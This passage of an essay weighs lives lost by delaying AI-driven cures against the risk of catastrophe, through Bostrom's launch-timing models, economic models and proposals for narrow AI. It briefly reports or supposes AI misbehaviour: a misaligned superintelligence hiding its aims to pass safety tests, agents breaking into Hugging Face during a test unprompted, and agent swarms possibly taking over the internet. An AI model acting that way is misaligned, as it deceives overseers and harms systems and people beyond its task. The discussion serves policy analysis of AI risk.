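These studies make it hard to dismiss deaths from delay as speculation, but the AI argument involves a much larger loss. The 155 million life-years in the earlier example are at least 500 times what Philipson and colleagues credited to faster review. Part of the difference is that they studied one country, but even if the whole world, with about 25 times as many people, had gained at the same rate, the AI figure would still be at least 20 times as large. It is that large because it is based on the assumption that AI would produce far better medicine than the ordinary stream of new drugs. Someone who expects AI only to deliver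 similar drugs slightly sooner should expect a delay to cause a much smaller loss of life.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists have also chosen to delay their own work. By the early 1970s biologists had learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards better.

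Researchers largely complied. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories, and many had to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as evidence grew that the work was safer than people had feared.

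The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, so it probably led to few deaths, although nobody seems to have measured this. The technique's first important medicine was human insulin, which bacteria produced in 1978 and the FDA approved in 1982. If the pause had delayed it by the full seven months, diabetics would still have had insulin from pigs and cattle. The guidelines that followed hindered research more. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England.

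The benefits of the pause are harder to determine. It gave scientists time to design the weakened bacteria, and it may have helped persuade Congress not to pass a stricter law. The feared epidemics never came. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later argued that the alarm had been needless. He may have been right about the danger, but nobody knew that in 1974. The pause was partly meant to find out, and that information was well worth a seven-month delay.

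The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments did little harm, largely because of how Berg and his colleagues designed it. They named the experiments that worried them, left the rest of biology alone and planned a meeting to reconsider. Companies had little money at stake, and the few laboratories able to do the work knew one another. A pause in AI would have none of these last advantages, but it could still be narrow, and how narrow it is would have a large effect on $t$.

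### Deaths from caution and deaths from haste

A patient who dies waiting for a good drug loses as much as one killed by a bad drug that was approved too early. If only the number of deaths matters, a regulator should accept nine deaths from approving drugs too early if that prevents ten from approving them too late.

Many people think a death caused by an unsafe drug is morally different from a death caused by a disease. But this distinction is a better defence for someone who merely fails to help than for someone who stops others from helping. In online debates about pausing AI, one opponent compares a pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. The reply is that forcing a scientist to retire early harms the scientist, but not the patients his discoveries might have helped, because those patients had no right to his work.

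Both comparisons involve force, so either could describe a law that bans companies from building advanced AI. Which one fits better depends on whether patients have any claim to undiscovered cures. Neither fits a company that slows its own research, or a charity that pays scientists to explain an old cure instead of looking for a new one, because neither organization stops anyone else from helping. Publicly funded laboratories are harder to classify, since patients have already paid for the work through their taxes. The complaint that people will die waiting is therefore stronger against a legal ban than against a voluntary slowdown, even if the same number of people die.

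The gun analogy doesn't settle the matter either, because it can be right to stop a surgeon whose operation endangers people in the next room. Consent makes a great difference. The people who risk most from a new drug are usually the people who hope it will help them. A dying patient may sensibly accept a drug that a regulator thinks too dangerous, which counts in favour of haste. But advanced AI could endanger people who never agreed to the risk. When another reader of the Planned Obsolescence post compared AI to an aeroplane that might crash, a commenter pointed out that everyone has to board this one.

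Regulators have other reasons, not all of them good, to prefer deaths from a delay to deaths from a harmful drug. If a drug kills patients, their doctors know what they took, newspapers print their photographs, and a committee can ask which official signed the approval. But nobody can tell which patients a delayed drug would have saved, because they die of the disease they already had. An official who wants to keep her job therefore has far more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. The political scientist David Seidman wrote that attempts to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation met an "exceedingly chilly reception" from people in drug policy. He also noted that the result depends on values that people can't easily quantify and may not share.

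People are more likely to protest a delay when they know what they are waiting for. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters and demanded faster access to experimental drugs. They could name the drugs, and many expected to die before the agency approved them. The FDA was already creating quicker routes to approval for drugs that treat life-threatening diseases, and in 1992 it began to approve some drugs based on early signs of benefit.

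Nobody can identify the patients who would die waiting for cures that AI might bring, because the drugs don't exist yet. A person who will die in 2041 of a disease that AI could have cured in 2040 has no way of knowing it, so governments could easily ignore these deaths. But the victims of an AI disaster are just as anonymous until it happens, and no industry speaks for them, whereas some of the richest companies in the world argue for the patients who would benefit from faster AI, partly for profit.

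Not all patients and families want to hurry. One reader of *The costs of caution* thought about the question while his wife was dying, and decided that the risks still justified caution, even though a cure would then come too late for people like her.

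## Models that weigh earlier cures against the risk of catastrophe

That reader decided without numbers, but the trade-off can be roughly calculated. On the middle estimate from the cost-of-delay formula, a one-year delay leads to 15.5 million deaths, or 0.19% of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive. If only the lives of people alive now count, and all count equally, the delay is justified when it lowers the probability of everyone dying by more than about 0.19 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.8%. A year of safety work that lowered the risk from 10% to 9% would save 82 million lives in expectation, more than five times the number lost to the delay.

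The break-even point depends on the guesses behind the 15.5 million figure. It is 0.04 points if AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths instead of half, and 0.76 points if AI were certain to prevent all of them.

The same calculation applies to human-led research. If explaining earlier findings delays medicine by a year every decade, it has to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.19 percentage points each decade to save as many lives as the delay loses. Research into how AI systems work might well do that, but research into how a lung drug works probably wouldn't, so its defenders would need some other reason for it.

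### Launch now or never

Bostrom favors a much shorter wait. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering bypass surgery. The surgery could kill the patient today, but without it, a small daily risk of death accumulates. He thinks this fits superintelligence better than the usual comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette avoids the danger, whereas everyone alive today will die anyway if nothing changes.

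Bostrom's simplest model compares only two options, launching at once and never launching. Someone whose chance of dying is $m$ every year can expect to live another $1/m$ years. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years. That makes the yearly risk before a launch, $m_0$, 1/40, or 2.5%. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. This risk, $m_1$, is 1/1,400, so people can expect to live another 1,400 years.

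Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the quality of life before and after, and let $x$ be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\,\frac{q_1}{m_1} > \frac{q_0}{m_0}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad x < 1 - \frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

If the launch lengthens life without improving it, the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If the launch adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

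Most of the gap between those two figures comes from ageing. The evidence on AI and medicine mainly concerns drugs for particular diseases, and such cures are closer to the 60-year case. Reaching 1,400 years would require a treatment that stops ageing, and no trial has come close to demonstrating one. The 97% figure therefore depends on the most ambitious medical forecast in the debate.

In replies to readers online, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to treat 97% as an acceptable risk. The model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching now raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. It also leaves out the most obvious alternative, launching later.

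### When to stop waiting

Suppose safety work makes the catastrophe risk $P$ fall continuously at a rate $k$. A rate of 0.2 means that the risk drops by about 18% a year. Now take someone who is alive and could wait a little longer, say a year. Waiting lowers the risk by about $kP$, and it gives them a year of ordinary life before the gamble. But they have a chance $m_0$ of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have gone well with probability $1-P$. The gains and losses balance when

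$$\frac{kP}{m_1} + 1 = \frac{m_0\,(1-P)}{m_1}.$$

Solving for $P$ gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}.$$

This agrees with the appendix to Bostrom's paper, which writes down life expectancy as a function of the launch date and finds its maximum. With a starting risk $p_0$, the best date is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+k)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

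or immediately, if the risk is already below $P^*$.

With $k$ at 0.2 and a starting risk of 50%, the rule sets the launch at 7.7 years, when the risk has fallen to about 11%. Life expectancy, measured from the start of the wait, is about 1,040 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. The same formulas give the other waits below.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 90% |
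|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 26 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.7 years | 20 years |
| 18% | 11% | 3.1 years | 7.7 years | 10.6 years |
| 63% | 2.4% | 2.1 years | 3.0 years | 3.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety work is neither fast nor hopeless. Fast work is soon finished, so a long wait is unnecessary, while if the work is hopeless, people die during the wait and the risk doesn't fall. The second result is the hardest to accept, since it implies that a society facing a 50% risk, with almost no idea how to reduce it, should go ahead with AI today.

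These waits are probably too short, though, because the model overstates how many people would die in the near term. A yearly risk of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 0.76% of the population. Bostrom is right that people have about 40 years left on average, but they don't die at a steady rate, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now.

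The rule depends on the death rate around the time of launch. If that rate is 0.76%, people should wait nearly 14 years, until the risk falls to 3.3%. That wait is a little too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it gets older. If the rate had risen to 1% by launch, the rule would give a wait of 12 years and a risk of 4.4%. Using the death rate around launch alone adds more than four years to the wait and cuts the risk at launch by more than half.

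It also explains much of the difference between Bostrom's answer and the exchange rate of 0.19 points. In his model, when the risk starts at 10%, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about 2.2 points. That is about eleven times the exchange rate, partly because of the high death rate and partly because he assumes that a launch that doesn't kill everyone is certain to give them long lives.

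### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom adds several complications, which the table shows for the example with a 50% starting risk and $k$ at 0.2. Each row includes the changes from the rows above.

| Assumption added | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 7.7 years |
| People value future years less, by 3% a year | 9.5% | 8.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 15.5% | 5.8 years |
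| People are averse to risk | 12.8% | 6.8 years |

Discounting here means caring less about a year of life simply because it comes later. It lowers the value of centuries of extra life, so people wait longer. The change in waiting time looks small, but in the first model a 3% discount rate cuts the threshold from 97% to 44%. At that rate, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life. So even if ageing is cured, the 97% figure depends on valuing life in the year 3000 as much as life next year.

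A better life after the launch favors launching earlier, up to a limit. Even if that life were infinitely good, the rule in this example would still be to wait about four years, until the risk fell to 22%, because the only aim would then be to reach the good future alive, and rushing into a launch that is likely to fail doesn't help. When the difference in quality is large enough, discounting also favors an earlier launch instead of a later one, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

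The model and ordinary intuition differ most over risk aversion. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. He therefore gives each extra quality-adjusted year less value than the one before, using a curvature that health economists have estimated from people's choices. In the middle version of this model, a life of $x$ discounted, quality-adjusted years has a value proportional to $x^{0.74}$.

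A person with those preferences would refuse the coin toss. But doubling $x$ multiplies its value by 1.67, so they would accept if the chance of dying were just under 40%. It is hard to believe many people would take a 39% chance of dying this afternoon to double the life they have left. The estimates come from choices about health and length of life, and may be a poor guide to how people would treat a single gamble with their lives. If people are much more cautious than the estimates imply, the waits in the table should be longer.

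### A short pause near the end

In the models so far, a year of safety work is equally useful whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks it will be most useful just after researchers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the work. He expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, slower progress for several years, and little progress after that.

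The waiting rule shows why this favours a brief pause. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the risk is 20% when the system is ready. In the first six months it falls at a rate of 1.5, to 9.4%. The threshold for launching at that rate is 1.6%, so the pause continues. Over the next year the risk falls at a rate of 0.5, to 5.7%, which is still above the 4.6% threshold for that rate. The rate then drops to 0.05, which raises the threshold to 32%. The risk is already below that, so the pause ends after 18 months.

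Bostrom finds that the best pause often lasts months or a few years. If people can also choose how quickly to reach the pause, speeding up beforehand is often best. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This strategy depends on the burst of safety progress happening, and on someone being able to stop a finished system from spreading while the work goes on. A society that sped up and then found that it couldn't pause would face the risk sooner, without the extra time to reduce it.

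He also models safety tests. At the start, the true risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. The probability that a system fails a test equals its true risk. By Bayes' rule, a single pass lowers the expected risk from 50% to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, with no fixed date.

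This part of the analysis is the most closely related to the power to correct, since Bostrom says that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on them. The model also assumes that a dangerous system can't pass on purpose. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom and Amodei, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims from its testers. A pass would then be much weaker evidence of safety than the arithmetic suggests, especially for the systems the testers most need to catch.

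In practice, nobody can simply choose the date. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, push research into military programmes or less careful countries, let computing power build up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends, or turn into a permanent ban. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its own lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates today's leads at a few months, too short for the 18-month pause in the example.

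### Who gains from haste

The average hides a conflict between people with very different amounts of time left. Someone with about five years to live has a 20% risk of dying each year. If the catastrophe risk starts at 50% and falls at the same 0.2 rate, then under the waiting rule that person should want a launch almost at once, when the risk is just under 50%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait 9.6 years, until the risk is about 7%. Neither is mistaken, because they face the same danger from AI but very different risks of dying from other causes.

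Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should generally prefer earlier dates, and so should people who are poor or miserable, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off, and he thinks this strengthens the case for speed.

On one view of a fair lifespan, it is bad to die before 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. If so, the young have the most at stake, and society should wait longer. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem worth little only when they come with illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

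Bostrom may well be right about the value of old people's lives, but an early launch also risks the lives of people with 60 years left. The model adds up everyone's expected years, so a large enough gain for one group can outweigh a risk forced on another. Bostrom notes that old people often care about their grandchildren and might accept a later launch for their sake, but he expects this to roughly cancel out because the young also care about their parents.

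### Putting a price on self-government

All these models treat failure as death, so they omit the case where everyone survives the launch but people have no control over their future. Bostrom doesn't put a number on that outcome, but his first formula could account for it through the quality of life after launch. The calculations that follow are illustrations and aren't in his paper.

Suppose losing control makes every year of life half as good. In the 1,400-year case, the highest acceptable risk of death falls only from 97% to 94%, because 1,400 years at half quality are worth 700 good ones, still far more than the 40 people would have without the launch. In the 60-year case, the years are worth only 30 good ones, so people should refuse the launch even if it carries no risk of death. The value of self-government can therefore reverse the decision if AI brings ordinary medical progress,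 but it has little effect if AI ends ageing.

If a safe launch offers people 1,400 years of life, losing control would have to destroy 97% of their quality of life before they should turn it down. The method makes almost any loss look acceptable if the life that follows is long enough, which should make us suspicious of it. The formula also can't represent a life worse than death, because Bostrom requires both quality weights to be positive. Some online critics consider permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI more likely than extinction. If such a life were as bad as a normal life is good, and lasted as long as life after a successful launch, each percentage point of that risk would count as much as two points of extinction risk.

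There is still a case for weighing self-government against years of life. People already give up some say over their lives for safety or comfort, and someone who refused to trade away any control would have to let millions die to keep a little of it. Researchers could ask people how many years of life they would give up to live in a society that governs itself, much as they ask patients how many years they would give up to be in good health.

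The answers would reflect what it feels like to live without control, which is part of control's value, but they would miss the part that Heidari and Mohseni compare to an election. If 90% of people would trade their vote for ten more years of life, that doesn't give them the right to trade away everyone else's votes. Self-government belongs to a group, whereas a quality weight applies to one person's life, so it is unclear what we would measure by adding up what each person would give up for self-government.

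The weights also leave out the role of control in correcting errors. Control barely changes the model's result when it is valued only as something people enjoy, but counting this role can reverse the result. If a society can no longer correct its AI when something goes wrong, that affects how long people live as well as how well. Suppose everyone survives the launch, but afterwards there is a 0.5% chance each year of a fatal mistake that nobody can fix. Life expectancy falls from 1,400 years to 175, and the threshold from 97% to 77%. If the yearly chance is above about 2.4%, people are better off never launching, however safe the launch itself is.

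### Incomes, learning and speed limits

In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), the economist Charles Jones uses a model of economic growth to ask under what conditions people should continue or stop rapid AI progress. As Bostrom summarises the model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has the same chance of causing extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

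A small calculation shows how much. Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year, has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and that people value a year of life at six times a year's income. If $T$ is the number of years for which the AI runs and $u$ is the value of a year of life at a given income, the planner chooses $T$ to maximise

$$e^{-0.01T}\;u\!\left(e^{0.1T}\right),$$

where today's income is 1. Economists often assume that every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's well-being, which they call log utility. The first of Jones's two models uses it, according to Markus' Academy (2023), which hosted a lecture by him. On that assumption, the planner here runs the AI for 40 years. Incomes rise about 55-fold, and the chance that everyone dies along the way is 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, at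 a risk of about 4%.

Both answers assume the same AI. The second planner is more cautious because even unlimited wealth could make a year of life only about a sixth more valuable than it is now, which is too little to justify a large risk of death.

Both planners accept more risk when the benefits of AI include better medicine. Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers mortality, because extra years of life don't lose value in the way that extra consumption does. The deaths that would occur during a delay are therefore a much better argument for speed than the prospect of greater wealth. For the same reason, slow clinical trials weaken the economic case for a dangerous AI more than slow growth would.

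Such results can depend on details that few readers will check. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, summarised Jones's paper for non-economists and extended the model. In August 2025 he corrected his results because an error in the code had hidden cases in which pausing was best.

Jones's planner knows how dangerous the AI is, but Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study what to do when nobody knows. In their model, a technology is either good or bad, and scaling it up is irreversible. People learn about it both by scaling it up, which may commit them to something harmful, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits.

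Delaying a technology can be worthwhile even if the delay makes it no safer, because people may learn enough to reject it if it is harmful. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of producing 10 units of benefit and a 10% chance of causing 100 units of harm. Launching it now has an expected value of −1, so people should refuse. Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether it is beneficial or harmful, but would reduce the benefit to 9 units. People could then launch it only if it were beneficial, which gives waiting an expected value of 8.1.

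The company building the technology may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about harm to others or gain more than its share from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. This limit caps how far the company may scale up by each date, and the cap moves as new information arrives. The company pays nothing while it stays below the cap and may not scale beyond it.

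The regulator sets the cap at the level society would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only public information. If the company goes slower than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to wait in case bad news arrives. Society benefits from that caution too, since it has at least as much to lose in relative terms. Among policies with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator will never have reason to abandon halfway, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels.

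The result supports pacing more than it supports a long pause. If people learn mostly from building larger systems, they learn little during a complete stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause premature in hindsight, because they assume that scaling since then has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They wrote this in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the assumption about harm already looks less secure.

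Their model doesn't estimate a number of years or lives, and they leave it to democratic debate to decide where the limit should be and who should set it. But human understanding has a practical use in their model that it lacks in Bostrom's formulas. The cap can depend only on what the regulator knows. A public that understands AI better can get more of the benefits at the same level of danger, so some of the effort that looks like delay may let people go faster later.

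### Consent, future people and the same dead patients

Häggström calls it reckless to recommend haste while companies are racing towards superintelligence. He objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but ignores most of their preferences. He expects that ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and would think you had lost your mind for asking. He regards it as paternalistic to reply that they haven't thought it through, and as a poor excuse for exposing them to a 95% risk.

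He is also angry that the paper never mentions consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring that of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint online that a surgeon can explain the odds and still leave the decision to the patient. That is a fair point, but a surgical patient can refuse the operation, while 8.2 billion people could not each refuse AI. The company building it also stands to make a great deal of money.

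Several readers said the model leaves out things people want, such as good lives for their children, the world's survival, and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people want these things, and suggested that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better. He also pointed out that most people already don't understand how their own devices work. Heidari and Mohseni could accept AI's help and still object, because somebody in the community understands today's devices and can be questioned about them.

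In the paper, $x$ can also stand for the share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. One critic imagined a launch that is certain to kill a randomly chosen 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. The first model rates this launch the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies, and most people would find it monstrous. The critic added that the 97% chance of everyone dying is worse, since the certain deaths would at least leave 240 million people to carry on. Bostrom answered that the simple model leaves out fairness and much else, and that killing people in a lottery may be different from letting technology advance. Both points seem right, but each is a reason not to decide by the formula.

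The deepest disagreement is about people who don't exist yet. On the person-affecting view, nothing would be lost if everyone became infertile tomorrow and lived out a happy life. One critic was confident that almost any politician would call that a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that he considers the person-affecting view only one of several that deserve consideration, and not correct by itself. He added that governments act as though they care much more about living citizens than about all possible future ones, and often leave later generations with large debts.

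Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom make a striking case for speed while keeping a disclaimer for anyone who objects. The complaint has some force, because people will remember the surgery analogy better than the paper's conclusion, which denies that it supports any particular policy.

The results also depend heavily on how much people care about future generations. One reader applied the waiting model to people who would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50%, this lengthens the wait from 7.7 years to about 16 and cuts the risk at launch from 11% to 2%. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best on the full impersonal view, but someone can reject that view and still want a much later date than the one that is best under the person-affecting model.

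Yudkowsky and Soares reject the trade altogether. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book, they grant that if superintelligence could be made to work, delaying it would lead to deaths. But they think a rushed superintelligence would kill everybody, including "exactly the same people" its supporters want to save.

The waiting rule already accounts for this, because it weights each death during the delay by the probability that the launch would have gone well. If the risk of catastrophe is 95%, 19 out of 20 patients who die waiting would have died in the launch anyway. If the risk is 10%, only one in ten would have. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is therefore very strong if they are right about the danger, but fairly weak if the danger is as low as many advocates of speed believe.

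Their other point doesn't depend on how likely disaster is. They say the sick have better hopes than a gamble on superintelligence, including ordinary medical research, narrower AI that helps with it, and preserving people's brains after death until medicine can restore them. In Bostrom's model, such measures would also favour a longer wait. If they halved the death rate in the 50% example, the best wait would grow from 7.7 years to 11, and the risk at launch would fall to 5.5%. He agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting decades, but he never estimates how likely one is without superintelligence. Several readers found this omission strange, given how many tables the paper includes.

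Brain preservation would help similarly if it worked, since a preserved patient wouldn't have missed the launch. Bostrom thinks current methods have a decent chance of being good enough, but hardly anyone signs up. Nobody has been revived, so a dying patient offered preservation in place of an earlier cure would have good reason to feel cheated. Faster trials and narrower medical AI are much easier to offer in good faith, and they shorten the wait for people dying now without making anyone else share the risk.

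## Whether early cures and human control can be had together

Many people in this dispute deny that anyone has to choose between cures and control. Doctors could use treatments before scientists can explain them. Companies could build AI that excels at medicine without building a superintelligence. Or the industry could slow down long enough to make its systems safe. These proposals would delay cures by very different lengths of time.

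### Use now, understand later

Heidari and Mohseni make four replies to the objection that human-led research leads to more deaths. The first, which does the most to answer it, is that their rules would cover what counts as understood in science, while society would stay free to use anything that has passed its tests. The lung drug could therefore go to patients as soon as it had passed its trials, and scientists could explain it afterwards, as happened with general anaesthesia.

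Their next two replies defend the effort that goes into explaining. The first is that a society using technology nobody understands is less able to foresee the consequences and correct them. The second is that, in the extreme, people's survival may depend on being able to rebuild or replace the systems they rely on. These are good reasons to study an AI that runs a power grid, but weaker reasons to study a lung drug, which a regulator can withdraw. Neither benefit helps a patient who dies because the staff who might have found her cure were explaining an older one.

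The fourth reply is a concession. When a need is extremely urgent, people may reasonably put speed ahead of understanding even in the research itself, so Heidari and Mohseni propose an "urgent-need track". Researchers on this track could leave both the experiments and the interpretation entirely to AI. The track has four conditions:

- The stakes are exceptional.
- The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, decide democratically to suspend the usual requirement.
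- The researchers disclose the suspension.
- The results get priority for later explanation.

People also direct the research throughout, which is hard to reconcile with letting AI do all the interpreting. Presumably the AI would work out what the data show, and people would decide what to do about it. The AI might conclude that the lung drug adds two years of life, and a regulator would judge whether that justified the side effects, but the regulator would be relying on the AI's account of them.

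It's also unclear what counts as exceptional. If cancer qualifies because it kills 10 million people a year, the track would cover much of medicine and no longer be an exception. If it doesn't, Heidari and Mohseni need to explain why a pandemic that killed a tenth as many people would. A better criterion might be how much time the shortcut saves. It could save weeks that matter during a pandemic, but very little time for a cancer drug that still faces years of clinical trials.

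A democratic decision takes time too. In the invented example of a disease whose new drug would save 25,000 people a year, a six-month debate would lead to 12,500 more deaths if the research had to wait for it. Governments could avoid most of this delay by deciding in advance which emergencies qualify.

It is doubtful that understanding would ever catch up. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't show until 1971 that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. His explanation helped later chemists design a new family of painkillers. One of these, Vioxx, harmed patients even though researchers knew a good deal about how it worked, and the warning came from people who monitored those patients.

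Aspirin was also a single drug, whereas AI might produce dozens of unexplained treatments. Once a drug sells well, its maker has little reason to pay for research into how it works, and an ambitious scientist may prefer to look for the next cure. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want funders to pay for this research and universities to give credit for it. It should start with findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, those on which many others depend, and those that bear on people's choice of goals.

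Suppose (the numbers are invented) that AI produces 20 new treatments a year and researchers can explain five. The backlog of unexplained treatments grows by 15 a year. But if only four of the 20 are dangerous enough to need an early explanation, researchers can keep up with those. It is hard to tell in advance which four they are. Thalidomide, for example, looked like an unusually safe sedative before it was found to cause birth defects.

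Heidari and Mohseni admit that some delay remains. In the earlier example, where explaining takes a tenth of all research effort, medicine falls a year behind every decade. If researchers explain only the most important fifth of findings, and each takes about the same effort to explain, the loss shrinks to about ten weeks a decade. That is a small delay in exchange for most of the protection, provided that funders keep paying for explanations after the patients have recovered.

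### Powerful tools instead of superintelligence

Using something first and understanding it later makes sense only if people can stop using it, and they may not be able to stop using a superintelligence. Some people therefore want to avoid building superintelligence and get cures from weaker or narrower systems instead.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to keep the future human by preventing the development of AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people all at once. He would still allow systems with only one or two of these properties. AlphaFold, for example, is far better than any person at predicting protein structures, but it can't do much else and doesn't act on its own. Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train or run any single AI system, and strict liability for companies whose systems combine all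 three properties.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, also wants to avoid an autonomous system without limits, but he does want to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". In *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, he says it would stay controllable and subordinate to people, and would concentrate on particular fields such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. He wants more technology, and faster. His proposal is harder to enforce than Aguirre's because an inspector can measure computing power, but nobody could easily tell whether a system was still humanist.

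Narrow systems have already done a lot for biology. In 2025, Google DeepMind followed AlphaFold with AlphaGenome, which predicts how changing one letter in a DNA sequence of up to a million letters would affect the activity of genes. This is useful because most of the variants linked to common diseases lie outside the DNA that codes for proteins, where their effects are hard to work out. In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaGenome matched or beat the best earlier systems on nearly every comparison. It also reproduced the known mechanism by which certain mutations switch on a cancer gene in one type of leukaemia.

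Neither system has goals of its own, and scientists choose every question the systems answer. But AlphaGenome has trouble with DNA that controls a gene from very far away, and predicting what a mutation does is still a long way from a treatment. Systems like these speed up individual steps of research. A person or another AI still has to read the literature, decide which prediction to follow up, write the code and plan the experiments.

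General models are good at those tasks. Suleyman's own example shows how hard it is to do without them. He says that Microsoft's health team has already previewed "medical superintelligence". In June 2025 the company reported that its diagnostic system had solved 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases, while experienced doctors, working without colleagues, books or software, averaged 20%. This specialised system worked by coordinating general-purpose language models, and the best version used OpenAI's o3. César de la Fuente's laboratory similarly combines its own narrow models with ChatGPT.

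Aguirre's version is less vulnerable to this objection than it first appears. It would still allow a general model that answers a doctor's questions but doesn't act on its own, because such a model has only two of the three properties. Medicine would mainly have to give up fully autonomous research agents and systems much smarter than people.

How much this would delay cures depends on which parts of medical research are slow. If tools under human supervision make discovery three times faster, the drug that needs four years of discovery and eight years of trials and other work would take 9.3 years. If autonomous AI makes discovery ten times faster, the drug would take 8.4 years, about 11 months less. For a cure that needs three such rounds in sequence, the difference is nearly three years. It would be larger if superintelligence could also shorten the trials, or if only superintelligence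 could stop ageing. So people who expect trials to remain slow would expect to lose fairly little time by giving up superintelligence, but those who share Amodei's hopes for a compressed century would be giving up most of what they hope for.

The proposal's biggest problem is that companies have already begun to build the kind of AI it would restrict. Claude "leads" about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, and agents from several companies can work for hours without help. A rule written today would have to restrict products that people already use. It would also have to cover systems assembled from permitted parts, such as a general model given a memory, laboratory tools and permission to act. Better algorithms also let companies do more with the same computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power would gradually stop working unless regulators kept lowering it.

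Narrow systems can be dangerous too. A model that designs proteins for medicine may also help someone design a toxin. But the danger comes mostly from people who misuse the model, and societies have some experience controlling dangerous materials and the people who handle them.

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a simpler version, a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If the ban were never lifted, any cures that depended on superintelligent AI would be lost, rather than delayed until researchers knew how to control it.

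### Amodei's extra year or two

Dario Amodei has probably done more than anyone to spread the idea that AI will soon cure most diseases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) repeats the forecast, now for the next five to ten years, and says his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later. He still concludes that companies must slow down.

Amodei gives two reasons. First, AI has been speeding up the development of AI since about the summer, and it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Second, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had told them to. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

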